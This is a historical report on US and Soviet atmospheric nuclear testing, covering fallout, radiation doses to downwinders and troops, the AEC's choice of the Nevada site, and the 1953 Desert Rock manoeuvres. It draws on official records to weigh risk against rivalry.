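# Atomic tests that exposed soldiers and downwinders, and what they show about risk-taking under rivalry

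## Fallout, radiation dose and the bodies that ran the tests

Between 1945 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union detonated several hundred nuclear weapons in the open air. Many of these atmospheric tests took place on their own soil, in the Nevada desert and on the Kazakh steppe. Both armies sent soldiers close to some of the detonations to train for nuclear war. Wind carried radioactive dust from others over farms, villages and towns. The soldiers are now called atomic veterans, and the civilians who lived under the dust are called downwinders. Both governments hid much of what they knew at the time.

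- 16 July 1945: the United States detonates the first nuclear device, Trinity, in New Mexico.
- July 1946: an American task force sets off two bombs among a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.
- August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb at the Polygon, its site near Semipalatinsk (now Semey) in Kazakhstan.
- January 1951: the United States begins testing in Nevada, and troops start exercises there later that year.
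- 1 March 1954: Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons, drops heavy fallout on inhabited Pacific atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat.
- September 1954: the Soviet army holds an exercise with a live bomb at Totskoye in Russia.
- Late 1958 to September 1961: both states stop testing, until the Soviet Union resumes.
- 5 August 1963: the two states and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

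The United States held its last atmospheric test on 3 November 1962, according to *For the Record* (Gladeck and Johnson, 1996), a history of the Pentagon's later effort to trace the men who took part in the tests. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had set off roughly two hundred shots (single test detonations) at or above ground level at their home sites. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, radiation researchers at the US National Cancer Institute, count 86 in Nevada and 118 at the Soviet Polygon in their survey for American Scientist (2006).

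### How a detonation exposes people

In the first minute after a nuclear explosion, the fireball emits gamma rays and neutrons. This prompt radiation weakens quickly with distance. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki it was a major cause of injury only within about 3 kilometres, so it matters for soldiers near ground zero (the point on the ground at or below the detonation) but hardly at all for a town a hundred kilometres away.

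Fallout is the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion, which wind can carry to towns. The explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter atoms, many of them radioactive, and the fireball vaporises these along with the rest of the bomb. As the fireball rises and cools, the vapour condenses into particles. Their size depends mostly on the height of the explosion. A fireball that touches the ground or engulfs a steel tower draws up soil and metal, and the radioactive vapour settles on heavy grains that fall within hours. When a bomb bursts high in the air, the vapour has little to mix with except the bomb's casing. The resulting particles are very fine, stay up for weeks or longer, and lose much of their radioactivity before they fall thinly over a vast area.

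The first two plutonium bombs shared a design and had about the same yield (explosive energy), some 21 kilotons of TNT, but they exploded at different heights. The Nagasaki bomb burst about 500 metres up and left minimal fallout, while the Trinity bomb was detonated on a 100-foot tower. The US Department of Energy historians Fehner and Gosling (2006) write in *Battlefield of the Cold War* that Trinity's off-site fallout was heavy, that several ranch families whom the Army had missed in its survey received significant exposures, and that livestock lost hair and suffered burns and bleeding. Stafford Warren, the chief medical officer of the wartime bomb project, reported that the dust had been "potentially a very dangerous hazard" over a band nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wanted any future site to have no population within at least 150 miles. The people who ran the later tests had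 therefore known about fallout since the first test.

The bodies that ran the tests could not predict exactly where fallout would land. Winds blow in different directions at different heights and pull the cloud apart, and rain can wash concentrated fallout onto ground far from the site. The highest doses usually occur within about 500 kilometres of the site, because the cloud is still dense there and its short-lived radioactive substances have not yet decayed.

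Fallout on the ground irradiates people from outside with gamma rays, which the walls of a house partly block. It also gets inside them, chiefly through food, and the most important substance they take in this way is iodine-131. It settles on pasture, cows and goats eat the grass, and the iodine passes into their milk. The human thyroid, a small gland in the neck, needs iodine and concentrates the radioactive form along with the ordinary one. Children are at greater risk because they drink more milk and have smaller, still-growing thyroids. Half the iodine-131 from a shot is gone in about eight days, as the National Cancer Institute's *Get the Facts about Exposure to I-131 Radiation* explains. Milk from a backyard animal therefore usually carried more than milk that had spent days in processing and shipping.

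Estimates in American Scientist show how much milk could affect the thyroid dose of a girl born in 1951 in St George, a Utah town east of the Nevada site. If she drank no milk, her thyroid received about 4 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation energy) over the next twenty years. Commercial cow's milk raised the dose to about 30 rad, and goat's milk to about 200. A warning about milk could have prevented most of the thyroid dose without moving the test site or cancelling any tests. IEER, an American advocacy institute, says the government knew of the danger from milk during most of the years of Nevada testing, but such a general charge needs evidence from the records of particular shots.

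### Units of dose

The roentgen (R) measures how strongly x-rays or gamma rays ionise air. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and the rem adjusts that energy for the damage done by each type of radiation. For gamma rays the three are roughly equal, so a reading of 5 R on a film badge (a piece of photographic film that records its wearer's exposure) means a dose of about 5 rem. Newer documents use the gray (Gy), which is 100 rad, and the sievert (Sv), which is 100 rem. A dose to the thyroid alone is far less dangerous than the same dose to the whole body, so thyroid and whole-body doses in this report are not directly comparable.

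The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Doses in Our Daily Lives* lists common radiation exposures for comparison, and its *Personal Annual Radiation Dose Calculator* gives the limits the commission enforces today.

| Exposure | Approximate dose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight | 0.002 rem | American Scientist |
| Chest x-ray | 0.01 rem | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Today's yearly limit for the public, on top of natural background | 0.1 rem | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
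| Average American in a year, all sources | 0.62 rem | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Full-body CT scan | 1 rem | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Today's yearly limit for radiation workers | 5 rem | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Whole-body dose that kills almost half of those exposed | 400 rem | American Scientist |

### Sickness within weeks and cancer after years

Acute radiation sickness occurs when a large dose in a short time kills cells faster than the body can replace them, above all in the bone marrow and the gut. Vomiting starts within hours, and hair loss, bleeding and infection follow over some weeks. The sickness has a threshold of about 100 rem, below which most people show no obvious illness. Doctors understood this pattern well by 1950 because they had seen it in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and officials planned the tests around it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation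 Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, judged in *The Bomb Tests*, a chapter of its report, that officials had guarded against acute effects with remarkable success.

Radiation causes cancer differently, by damaging the DNA of a cell that survives and may give rise to a tumour years later. A higher dose raises the chance of cancer but does not make the cancer worse. Leukaemia and thyroid cancer appear within about a decade of exposure and other tumours later, and the added risk lasts for life. In most cases doctors cannot tell from a tumour whether radiation caused it, which has made it hard for claimants to prove their claims.

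Around 1950, experts knew from decades of experience with x-rays and radium that radiation could cause cancer. They did not know how many cancers a given dose would cause, or whether small doses caused any. These doubts led them to lower the limits for workers. In 1934 an international commission had set a "tolerance dose" of 0.2 R a day, and its American counterpart halved this in 1936, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. A US Army training text, *Maximum Permissible Dose*, records that the limit fell to 0.3 R a week, or about 15 R a year, in 1949. By the time the National Bureau of Standards published the American committee's new recommendations in *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation* (1954), the term "tolerance dose", meaning one that supposedly did the body no harm, had given way to "permissible dose", meaning one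 whose risk somebody had decided to accept.

Internal government documents show the same doubt. A December 1952 report on how close troops could stand to a detonation stated that "there is no known tolerance for nuclear radiation", but also that there was no evidence of injury within certain limits. In 1947 the head of the Veterans Administration was already worried enough about future disability claims that his advisers proposed a confidential "Atomic Medicine Division" to handle them. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the division never became active, but the proposal makes it hard to argue that nobody had considered delayed harm.

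Most regulators now work with the linear no-threshold assumption. It holds that the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to dose, all the way down to zero, so that no dose is entirely safe. For a group of people with doses d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, the expected number of extra cancer deaths is

extra deaths = r × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. If risk is proportional to dose, with no threshold, that means about eight extra deaths among 10,000 people exposed to 1 rem each, or among 100,000 people exposed to a tenth of a rem each. If there were a threshold at, say, 5 rem, neither group would have any extra deaths. Direct observation cannot show which is right at such doses, because cancer kills about 2,500 of every 10,000 Americans and chance alone shifts that total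 by forty or so in either direction, far more than the eight extra deaths. The no-threshold assumption is extrapolated from people who received much higher doses, mainly bomb survivors. Around 1950 it was not yet the accepted rule for cancer, and early worry about fallout centred on inherited mutations, which later studies of exposed populations have not found.

### Who ran the tests and who set the limits

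Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to move the bomb from Army to civilian control. Its five civilian commissioners took over the wartime project's laboratories and factories, along with a government monopoly on atomic research. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the AEC.

The AEC had two conflicting jobs. It designed the weapons through its laboratory at Los Alamos and needed tests to prove them, but it was also responsible for safety at the Nevada and Pacific sites. It was the country's main source of expertise on how radiation affects people. For its own workers, it used a limit of 3 R per thirteen weeks, taken from a private body, the National Committee on Radiation Protection. That quarterly dose is equivalent to three full-body CT scans, and the limit allowed up to 12 R a year, compared with 5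 R today.

In 1951 Los Alamos asked the AEC's chief of biology and medicine, Shields Warren (not to be confused with Stafford Warren), for "official but unpublicized authority" to let test staff receive up to 3.9 R, presumably calculated as thirteen weeks at 0.3 R. Warren agreed, but remarked that his division did not take excesses lightly. Britain and Canada, partners in the American tests, pressed for a cap of 0.9 R in any one week. The AEC objected that this would make testing in Nevada impractical. A weekly cap is stricter for a test site than a quarterly one, because a man there may receive most of a quarter's exposure in a single day. The AEC was probably right, but it was arguing from the needs of the programme when its task was to say what people could safely receive.

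At least some of the AEC's health staff took the danger seriously. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, wrote in a 1956 internal letter that "the only good exposure is zero". Secrecy kept worker safety out of public debate, so worried insiders could appeal only to their superiors. According to the Federal Radiation Council's first report, Congress held its first public hearings devoted to fallout in 1957, when the Nevada site had been in use for six years.

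The Department of Defense (DOD) wanted the tests so it could learn what the weapons did to equipment and how men would behave near them. It was responsible for its troops' safety, and for the 1953 exercises the AEC let it set its own, higher radiation limit for them.

In the Soviet Union, a secret directorate built the bombs and reported to a committee under the security chief, Lavrenty Beria. In 1953 it became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name. The armed forces ran the Polygon. The ministry and the military shared the work there much as their counterparts did in Nevada, but without an elected legislature to question them or a free press to report on the fallout.

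### The question as an inequality

Each decision to fire a shot, or to march men towards one, set a hoped-for gain against harm to the state's own people. Let B be the expected gain from not waiting, that is, from testing now and at home when a later date, a remoter site or a better wind was available. Let H be the expected harm to the state's own soldiers and citizens, and w the weight that the deciding body gives to that harm. The state goes ahead when

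B > w × H.

H has to be based on the evidence available at the time, so it would be unfair to hold officials of 1951 to a risk figure from the 1990s. That evidence includes warnings from an agency's own doctors that the risk was higher, so it would be just as wrong to accept a low agency estimate that ignored them. An agency that dismisses such a warning has lowered w, even if its paperwork records the result as a small H.

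Let w be 1 when the body gives harm the same weight it would give comparable harm with no rival involved, so that underweighting means a w below 1. A decision to test shows only that w was less than B divided by H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 10 and that a rival close behind makes B 50. The state will then test at any w below 5, even if it gives its citizens their full ordinary weight. Rivalry has changed the decision through B, by making delay worse for the state. If B were only 5 and the state still tested, w would have to be below 0.5, which is underweighting, but an outside observer would see the same decision in both cases.

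Low-cost precautions are more revealing. If a precaution costs c and would prevent an expected harm h, a body that knowingly skips it gives that harm a weight w below c/h. Nobody can now say what a month's lead over Moscow was worth in 1953, but it is much easier to estimate the cost of waiting a day for the wind, giving each man a film badge or making a radio announcement about milk. Where that cost was small compared with the harm the precaution would have prevented, the upper bound on w is low.

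A low w does not by itself show that rivalry was the cause. Secrecy can also produce a low w, as can contempt for poor and remote people or a timetable that nobody wants to disturb. To attribute it to rivalry, we need a comparison, such as evidence that the same body took more care over similar doses in work unrelated to the race, or became more careful when the race slackened. Without such a comparison, we need papers in which officials treat the rival as a reason to give the harm less weight, not just as a reason to hurry.

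At a 1950 meeting of a Department of Defense medical committee, one military participant said of men on atomic missions that the chance that "you may get cancer 20 years later is just of no significance to us". He was talking about war, in which he expected a high percentage of those men not to come back. On that assumption, he was right to discount a cancer that few of them would live to develop. If planners discounted cancer the same way in a peacetime exercise, from which nearly everyone went home, they gave too little weight to the harm.

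## The decision to test in Nevada

After Trinity, the United States exploded no bomb on its own mainland for five and a half years. When officials planned the 1948 tests, President Truman opposed a continental site, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a return to New Mexico because, as General Eisenhower said, the public would fear it. According to *Origins of the Nevada Test Site* (Fehner and Gosling, 2000), the government instead moved 142 islanders off Enewetak, a Pacific atoll, and sent a task force with destroyers, constant air cover and most of the country's skilled bomb designers. The task force set off three bombs there, in heat and humidity that made safety work harder and under winds that were difficult to forecast.

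Before the series was over, Rear Admiral William Parsons proposed looking for a test site in the United States, partly for convenience and partly to calm the public. It was "high time to lay the ghost of an all-pervading lethal radioactive cloud", he wrote in a May 1948 memorandum reprinted in IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books regarding the decision to locate the test*. Lieutenant General John Hull, who commanded the task force, passed the idea on but expected political trouble until people would accept explosions within a hundred miles or so of their homes. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, thought "policy and psychological considerations" counted strongly against it. Both supporters and opponents worried mainly about public feeling. Parsons wrote his memorandum more than a year before the first Soviet bomb, so the wish to test in the United States did not come from the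 arms race alone.

### The Nutmeg study

The military gave the question to Captain Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist who had been at Enewetak, and called his study Project Nutmeg. He was asked only whether tests inside the country were physically feasible. He concluded that they would do no harm if the weather was right and the bomb stood on a high tower over prepared ground, so that the fireball drew up little soil. He thought the AEC could test "in perfect safety" in the arid Southwest 40% of the time during two-thirds of the year.

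The prevailing winds would carry some radioactivity east over inhabited land. Hutchinson called the danger negligible, but he offered another site for anyone who would not accept that danger. The site was on the Carolina coast between Cape Hatteras and Cape Fear, where west winds would blow the debris out to sea and the Gulf Stream would carry it away. Good weather would be rarer there, occurring 20 to 30% of the time during two-thirds of the year.

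AEC staff flew over that coast and found people living on almost all the useful land. Many would have to leave, some for good, and the government would have to control shipping during tests. In March 1949 the AEC concluded that a continental site was "not desirable" except in a national emergency.

### Korea and the search for a nearer site

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on its own territory in August 1949, far sooner than most Americans expected. In January 1950 Truman approved faster work on the hydrogen bomb. The AEC was already planning Greenhouse, a series of four shots at Enewetak in spring 1951, two of which would explore fusion. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the US armed forces needed their ships and aircraft for the war.

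Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal, asked the Department of Defense in July to reopen the search for a continental site, because a national emergency was now "at least, possible". Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson replied on 4 August, in a letter that the AEC circulated in *Atomic Weapons Tests* (1950). The Joint Chiefs might postpone Greenhouse or make it smaller, he wrote, and he had no objection to a search for other locations "outside the United States". By then AEC and military staff had already drawn up a list of sites inside it. Fehner and Gosling give their estimates:

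| Site | People downwind within 125 miles | Obstacles and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas bombing range, Nevada | 4,100, without Las Vegas | Government already held the land |
| White Sands, New Mexico | Over 15,000 | Government already held the land; a change of wind could endanger El Paso |
| Dugway, Utah | Over 350,000 | Government already held the land; close to Salt Lake City |
| North Carolina coast | Not given | At least a year to obtain land; far from Los Alamos |
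| Texas Gulf coast | Not given | At least a year to obtain land; winds blow onshore |
| Alaska and Canada | Not given | Poor access and few harbours; in Canada, also a short working season and long negotiations |

Staff had based the figure of 4,100 on a firing area in the north-west of the range. A contractor then recommended two valleys in the south, Frenchman Flat and Yucca Flat, which were nearer to an airfield and hidden from public roads, and the AEC tested there instead. Frenchman Flat is only 65 miles from Las Vegas, which had 25,000 people at the time, according to the Nevada National Security Site. The 125-mile radius was also shorter than the 150 miles Stafford Warren had wanted after Trinity, and less than half the distance over which fallout can be heavy.

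On 1 August 1950 a group of experts including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller met to consider the radiation hazard. They judged that a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower would keep doses within an "emergency tolerance dose" everywhere outside a half-circle 100 miles in radius, north and east of the site. Forecasters would have to be 99.9% sure of ten hours without rain. Even in good weather the group expected measurable fallout off the site, and Fermi suggested warning people near the upper end of the dose range to stay indoors and take showers. The group did not expect anyone to be hurt, but thought some people would probably receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe".

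In mid-September the Joint Chiefs decided that they could spare the ships for Greenhouse after all, but the AEC kept pressing for a continental site because it expected to test often and did not want to depend on one distant atoll again. Dean persuaded Truman of the need on 25 October. In November, designers at Los Alamos found possible flaws in the Greenhouse devices and asked for several small shots before the series began, so the AEC now needed a nearer site by then.

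### The AEC's paper of December 1950

James McCormack, the AEC's director of military application, took his recommendation to the commissioners on 12 December. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, he listed four criteria for a site:

- Radiological safety: few people nearby, and favourable weather that forecasters could predict.
- Physical requirements: several hundred square miles of flat or smooth land, and water for a camp of about 2,000 people.
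- Availability: land that the government already controlled, so that work could start at once.
- Operational facilities: good transport, communications and power, and a town close by to house and supply the workers.

McCormack called radiological safety the "most critical" problem in choosing a site. But he also wrote that closeness to Los Alamos "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects", and that the "over-riding requirement" was rapid progress in weapons. He wanted small tests to become "a routine laboratory activity".

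His choice shows his priorities better than these phrases do. White Sands was closer to Los Alamos than Nevada was, but he rejected it, partly because more people lived downwind. So safety mattered, but only in choosing among sites that were ready immediately. McCormack had dropped the Carolina coast and an area in central Nevada because the government did not own the land and buying it would take time. He also objected to Carolina because its weather was good on average but few actual days matched that average, so tests there might face long delays.

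McCormack wrote little about the people downwind. He compared the populations of quarter-circles reaching 125 miles downwind of each site and reported that Nevada's held the fewest people, but in the body of the paper he gave neither their number nor the dose they might receive. He wrote that shots of up to 25 kilotons could "certainly" stay within acceptable safety limits, that shots of up to 50 kilotons "probably" could, and that experience might later raise those figures considerably. He promised much better safety than at Trinity, through higher towers, paved ground and scheduling shots around the weather. These were real improvements, although safety at Trinity had been poor. He added that "judicious handling" of public information must make people accept the safety measures.

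The National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1950), which Truman approved on 18 December, put access to Los Alamos first among the criteria for a test site, good communications second and "adequate radiological safety" third. It said that some of the most urgent tests could "certainly be conducted well within acceptable limits" of public safety, but left out the August group's expectation that some people might receive more radiation than doctors considered absolutely safe. It also said that the country still needed Enewetak, or somewhere as remote, for tests whose hazards might exceed "the limits acceptable in the United States". In practice, this left the Marshall Islanders to face the greater hazards.

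In January 1951, shortly before the first shots, Dean asked about the remaining danger. Charles Dunham, chief of the AEC's medical branch, told him that a fairly large explosion might cause trouble if heavy rain fell on a populated area within two hours. Dean asked whether he meant slight burns to the skin. According to Fehner and Gosling, Dunham replied that nothing worse than that could happen to anyone. He did not mention cancer, which doctors already knew radiation could cause. If Dean relied on this answer, he underestimated the harm before deciding how much weight to give it.

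### What waiting would have cost

The men who chose Nevada had strong reasons to hurry. The Soviet Union had the bomb, China was entering the Korean War, and an enemy might close the only American test site. An official summary, *Continental Tests*, adds that Los Alamos needed to test more often than it could overseas. The flaws in the Greenhouse devices added urgency, because planners believed that shots fired after early February 1951 would come too late to help. Buying land in Carolina would have taken a year and missed that date. The AEC dropped the first bomb on Nevada on 27 January, less than six weeks after Truman's approval. It planned five shots for the series, four of them small, and all were to be dropped from aircraft and burst in the air. The gain from haste was large in this case, and the expected harm was fairly small because bombs that burst high up leave little fallout nearby.

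That reasoning applies to a few weeks in early 1951, but not to the tower shots that followed for years, and the AEC had always meant the site to last. Buying land would have taken time only once, and if the AEC had started on the Carolina coast in December 1950 and used Nevada in the meantime, it might have had the land by early 1952. It is uncertain whether tests there would have done less harm, since families would have lost their homes and the wind might not have blown as Hutchinson predicted. But McCormack's paper did not compare a year's delay with the fallout from many years of testing.

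The 1950 plan already included a cheaper alternative, which was to reserve Nevada for small shots and send large ones to the Pacific. The AEC set a limit of 50 kilotons for Nevada, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the AEC exceeded it by 10 kilotons in 1953. This proves that the limit was not firm, but not that anyone downwind received a higher dose, because fallout depends heavily on the height of the explosion.

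### The reviews of 1954 and 1955

Officials had doubts about the site even before the 1953 series. Carroll Tyler, the manager of the AEC's Santa Fe Operations Office, wrote that recent tests had produced "certain unanticipated effects" and proposed a thorough review. In *Study of Operational Future*, he asked, among other things, whether the site's limitations would force the AEC to abandon it. He proposed giving the weapons laboratories three seats in the study group because they were the site's main users, and giving the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine one seat. Tyler later chaired the committee that carried out the review, and the director of Los Alamos was a member. The committee reported in February 1954, after fallout from the 1953 shots had reached towns in Nevada and Utah, and recommended staying in Nevada under tighter rules.

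The AEC sent the report to two groups of outside advisers and included their replies in *Use of the Nevada Proving Grounds* (1954). The General Advisory Committee, its senior scientific advisers, knew of "no substitute" for continental tests if the country was to keep its lead. E. C. Stakman, chairman of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine, wrote that speed was "essential to national survival" and that "some risks, immediate and long term, must be accepted". In terms of the inequality, he was arguing that the gain was very large. He did not argue that harm to citizens mattered less because of the Soviet Union, and he wanted the government to acknowledge the risks "frankly and publicly".

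His committee also asked for precautions. It wanted at most ten shots a year, normally with no more than three large tower shots among them, and a smaller trial before anyone fired 50 kilotons from a 500-foot tower. It urged wider studies of how fallout moves through food chains, and named iodine among the elements that researchers should examine more closely. This was three years after testing began in Nevada. In June 1954 AEC staff accepted the trial shot but rejected the annual cap, on the ground that weapons development needed flexibility. Their proposed limits depended on height:

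| Type of shot | Proposed maximum yield |
|---|---|
| On or below the surface | 1 kiloton |
| 300-foot tower | 25 kilotons |
| 500-foot tower | 50 kilotons |
| Dropped from an aircraft, fireball clear of the ground | 80 kilotons |

The staff also wanted crews to fire marginal shots only in stable weather and to accept repeated postponements. By the following winter, the delays had raised doubts about using Nevada. On 23 February 1955, during a new test series there, the commissioners discussed a letter from Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee that oversaw them. A weather scientist had told him that only about one day in 25 met all the safety criteria. Anderson did not want to loosen the criteria if public safety required them, but he asked whether Nevada was still efficient for anything except very small shots. The AEC had turned down Carolina in 1950 partly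 because it feared long waits, and under the stricter rules it now faced them in Nevada too.

The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955) include a transcript. Lewis Strauss, the chairman since 1953, said that if the decision were his alone he would put the two large shots on a ship to Enewetak. He said this might take 60 or 90 days, but waiting for the weather in Nevada might take just as long. Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, had already warned that going to the Pacific would set the weapons programme back a lot, and he called Strauss's idea "a serious decision". Commissioner Thomas Murray did not believe anyone would carry out the move. "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests -- nothing," he said, though he was willing to look for another site, perhaps in Alaska, before the next series.

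Strauss mentioned that two Las Vegas newspapers had defended the site. Libby approved, saying people had to learn that "part of the facts of life are fallout". Strauss replied that this was all right for those who did not live next door to it. He added that clouds heading east passed over the towns of Pioche and St George, "which they apparently always plaster". During the same series, the commissioners let a general decide on a shot that might put slight fallout on St George. He was to follow the safety criteria they had approved.

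Strauss estimated that moving the two large shots as a precaution would cause a delay of three months at most, and possibly none. His colleagues thought the drawbacks were much greater. But nobody in the transcript estimated the doses that people in St George might receive or the illnesses that might follow. John Bugher, the director of the Division of Biology and Medicine, was listed as attending but said nothing in this part of the meeting. Nobody mentioned the Soviet Union either. The commissioners talked about the schedule, the weapons programme and public opinion, which suggests that by 1955 they were so used to testing in Nevada that they could set aside a precaution without citing the Soviet rivalry again.

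In public Strauss sounded less worried. According to the newspaper report *Dangers from Tests*, he said in Washington in April that fallout from Nevada had "barely added" to natural radiation. That may have been fair as an average for the whole country, but the average did not show how much fallout the people of St George were exposed to.

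## The Desert Rock exercises: troops near the detonations

About nine months after the AEC began exploding bombs in Nevada, the Army brought combat troops there to train. It ran eight exercises, Desert Rock I to VIII, from a camp near the test site between 1951 and 1957. At least 40,000 men from all the armed services took part, according to *Brass Wanted to ‘Erase’ Soldiers’ Fear of Radiation*, a Los Angeles Times article on formerly secret Pentagon papers.

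### What the Army wanted

Military leaders thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could begin at any time, and they expected both sides to use atomic weapons against troops in the field. No army had attacked through the gap such a weapon would leave in enemy lines. Officers wanted to know how deep a trench had to be to protect soldiers, what a detonation would do to tanks and radios, and how soon afterward troops could advance.

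The U.S. Army's official report, *Exercise Desert Rock I*, describes the plan for the first exercise. The planners imagined that two enemy armies had landed on the north-west coast in August 1951 and driven south as far as central California and Nevada. An American corps would drop an atomic bomb on them and counter-attack. A battalion of paratroopers was to act out a small part of this scenario. The men would dig a position about 3,500 yards from ground zero, leave most of their equipment there with a film badge in each foxhole, and withdraw seven miles for the explosion. They would then return by truck, inspect the position, attack across part of the contaminated ground and go back to camp for decontamination.

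The Army also wanted to make soldiers less afraid of radiation. Its leaders believed that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left the men with an exaggerated fear of it, which one general in 1951 called a "combat unfavorable psychology". A Pentagon briefing paper of February 1953 proposed to rid the troops of "folklore and superstition" about atomic explosions, and radiation in particular, and the exercises were to serve as "an emotional vaccination".

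This aim was reasonable for bombs that burst high in the air. Shot Charlie, which troops watched in April 1952, exploded about 3,500 feet up. An hour later, surveyors found readings of 0.01 R an hour or more only within a kilometre of ground zero (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 2021). At the edge of that circle, a man would have had to stand for 100 hours to receive 1 R. A soldier who refused to cross such ground for fear of radiation would have been wrong. But several of the 1953 manoeuvres took place at tower shots, which leave far more fallout nearby.

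### From seven miles to 7,000 yards

At Desert Rock I the troops watched from seven miles away, the minimum distance the AEC set for its own staff at the site. But in the imaginary battle, the division's front line was only 7,000 yards (about four miles) from the bomb. Early in 1952 the DOD asked the AEC to let troops watch from that distance in Desert Rock IV.

The Division of Military Application at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was willing to agree, but Shields Warren, who headed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, was not. He explained why in a memorandum on the AEC's *Draft Staff Paper on Troop Participation in Operation Tumbler-Snapper* (Tumbler-Snapper was the 1952 test series). He accepted that his division should not set standards for the armed forces, but argued that the AEC was responsible for the test site, which was valuable to it and which the public had accepted.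 He expected the press to greatly exaggerate any accident. The bombs were experimental, so nobody could predict their yield accurately, and nobody could guarantee that an aircraft would drop one in exactly the right place. He thought fallout was very unlikely to be a hazard.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments correctly describes Warren's dissent as based on safety, but he was worried about blast. He did not mention cancer, and he treated the injury of a soldier largely as a threat to keeping the Nevada site open. He may have chosen the argument he thought would work best, since he was writing to the general who ran the weapons programme and needed the site.

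The Division of Military Application overruled Warren, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told the DOD that the commission "would enter no objection" to troops at 7,000 yards or more, provided that they took proper precautions. He probably did so in a letter to a General Loper that the National Security Archive dates to 2 April 1952, less than three weeks before the troops watched Charlie. When the division reviewed the exercise afterwards, its reviewers generally supported the manoeuvres but questioned whether it had been wise to depart from the AEC's standard. They also raised the possibility of "delayed" casualties, which Warren had left out of his memorandum.

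### The Army sets its own limits

The DOD then ordered a study of how close troops should come to detonations in peacetime. In December 1952, the study recommended allowing soldiers higher doses than AEC staff because soldiers would be exposed "very infrequently". The DOD also offered to take full responsibility for the safety of its troops at the site.

The AEC agreed to let the DOD choose its own safety criteria for the areas in which the troops of Desert Rock V would manoeuvre. It reasoned that only the military could judge what hazards its men had to face in training. It added that its own limits were realistic and that an operation that exceeded them "may become a hazardous one". The AEC had given up the power to enforce those limits, but it asked for a copy of the Army's safety plan so that it would know which ones the Army was exceeding, and by how much.

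*Shot BADGER* (Massie, Maag and colleagues, 1982), an official history of one of the 1953 shots, lists the limits for that series. The table compares them with the AEC's ordinary limit for workers.

| Group | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AEC workers | 3 R | 13 weeks |
| Staff of the 1953 tests | 3.9 R | 13 weeks, or the whole series |
| Troops in Desert Rock V | 6 R | Six months |
| Officer volunteers | 10 R | One shot, with at most 25 R for the series |

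For ordinary troops, the difference is smaller than it looks. A worker who received 3 R in each of two successive quarters also reached 6 R in six months, and he could go on doing so for years, whereas most soldiers came to Nevada for one exercise. If the risk of cancer depends on the total dose, the argument from infrequent exposure was fair, provided somebody measured what each man received. It was weaker for the volunteers, who could receive almost as much in one morning as a worker was allowed in a year.

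Some officers wanted to allow much higher doses. Brigadier General James Cooney called the limits used in industry and laboratories "infinitesimal." He recommended that the military accept 100 R in a single exposure, about the threshold for radiation sickness, but the Army stayed far below that.

After the AEC made an exception for troops, it made others, and by the mid-1950s it had a regular procedure for waiving its limits for particular military projects. Thomas Shipman, the Los Alamos health chief, disliked this practice. He wrote in 1956 that it was all very well to have a commander who "by a stroke of the pen can absolve our radiologic sins", but that he did not believe "overexposures are washed away by edict". In another memorandum that year, he warned a colleague at the AEC that once somebody pushed the button, "you have to live with the results no matter what they are".

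### A manoeuvre at shot Badger

On 18 April 1953, 2,167 Marines took part in a manoeuvre at shot Badger, a bomb on a 300-foot tower. The Marine Corps wanted to try using helicopters to carry men quickly into a gap opened by an atomic weapon. Before they came to Nevada, the Marines attended lectures and watched films of earlier exercises. Two days before the shot, they rehearsed on the ground, with a mock countdown and a walk among the tanks, howitzers, uniformed dummies and live sheep that the bomb would hit.

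The first trucks left camp at 11.17 on the night of the 17th and reached the trenches, 4,000 yards from the tower, at 1.35 in the morning. The last arrived at about 2.25. Officers then briefed the men over loudspeakers. At 4.25 everyone got into the trenches, and at 4.33 the Marines knelt and braced themselves against the wall nearest the tower.

The bomb exploded at 4.35. It yielded 23 kilotons, when its designers had expected 40. Warren had warned about this kind of error, though in this case the smaller blast was safer. The flash lit up Las Vegas like daylight. After the shock wave passed, two battalions climbed out, formed up in thick dust and advanced north towards ground zero. A radiation safety officer drove ahead of them in a jeep. Each platoon also had two monitors with survey meters, who recorded their readings for later study but did not report them to the units.

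A north-east wind of ten to fifteen knots, blowing from the direction of ground zero, then brought fallout down on the right-hand battalion of 862 men. The battalion had gone less than 500 yards when its pocket dosimeters (pen-sized instruments readable on the spot) passed 3 R. It turned back to the trenches and took no further part. Some men had exceeded the 6 R limit by the time they left the area. The highest dosimeter reading was 7.5 R, 36 minutes after the explosion.

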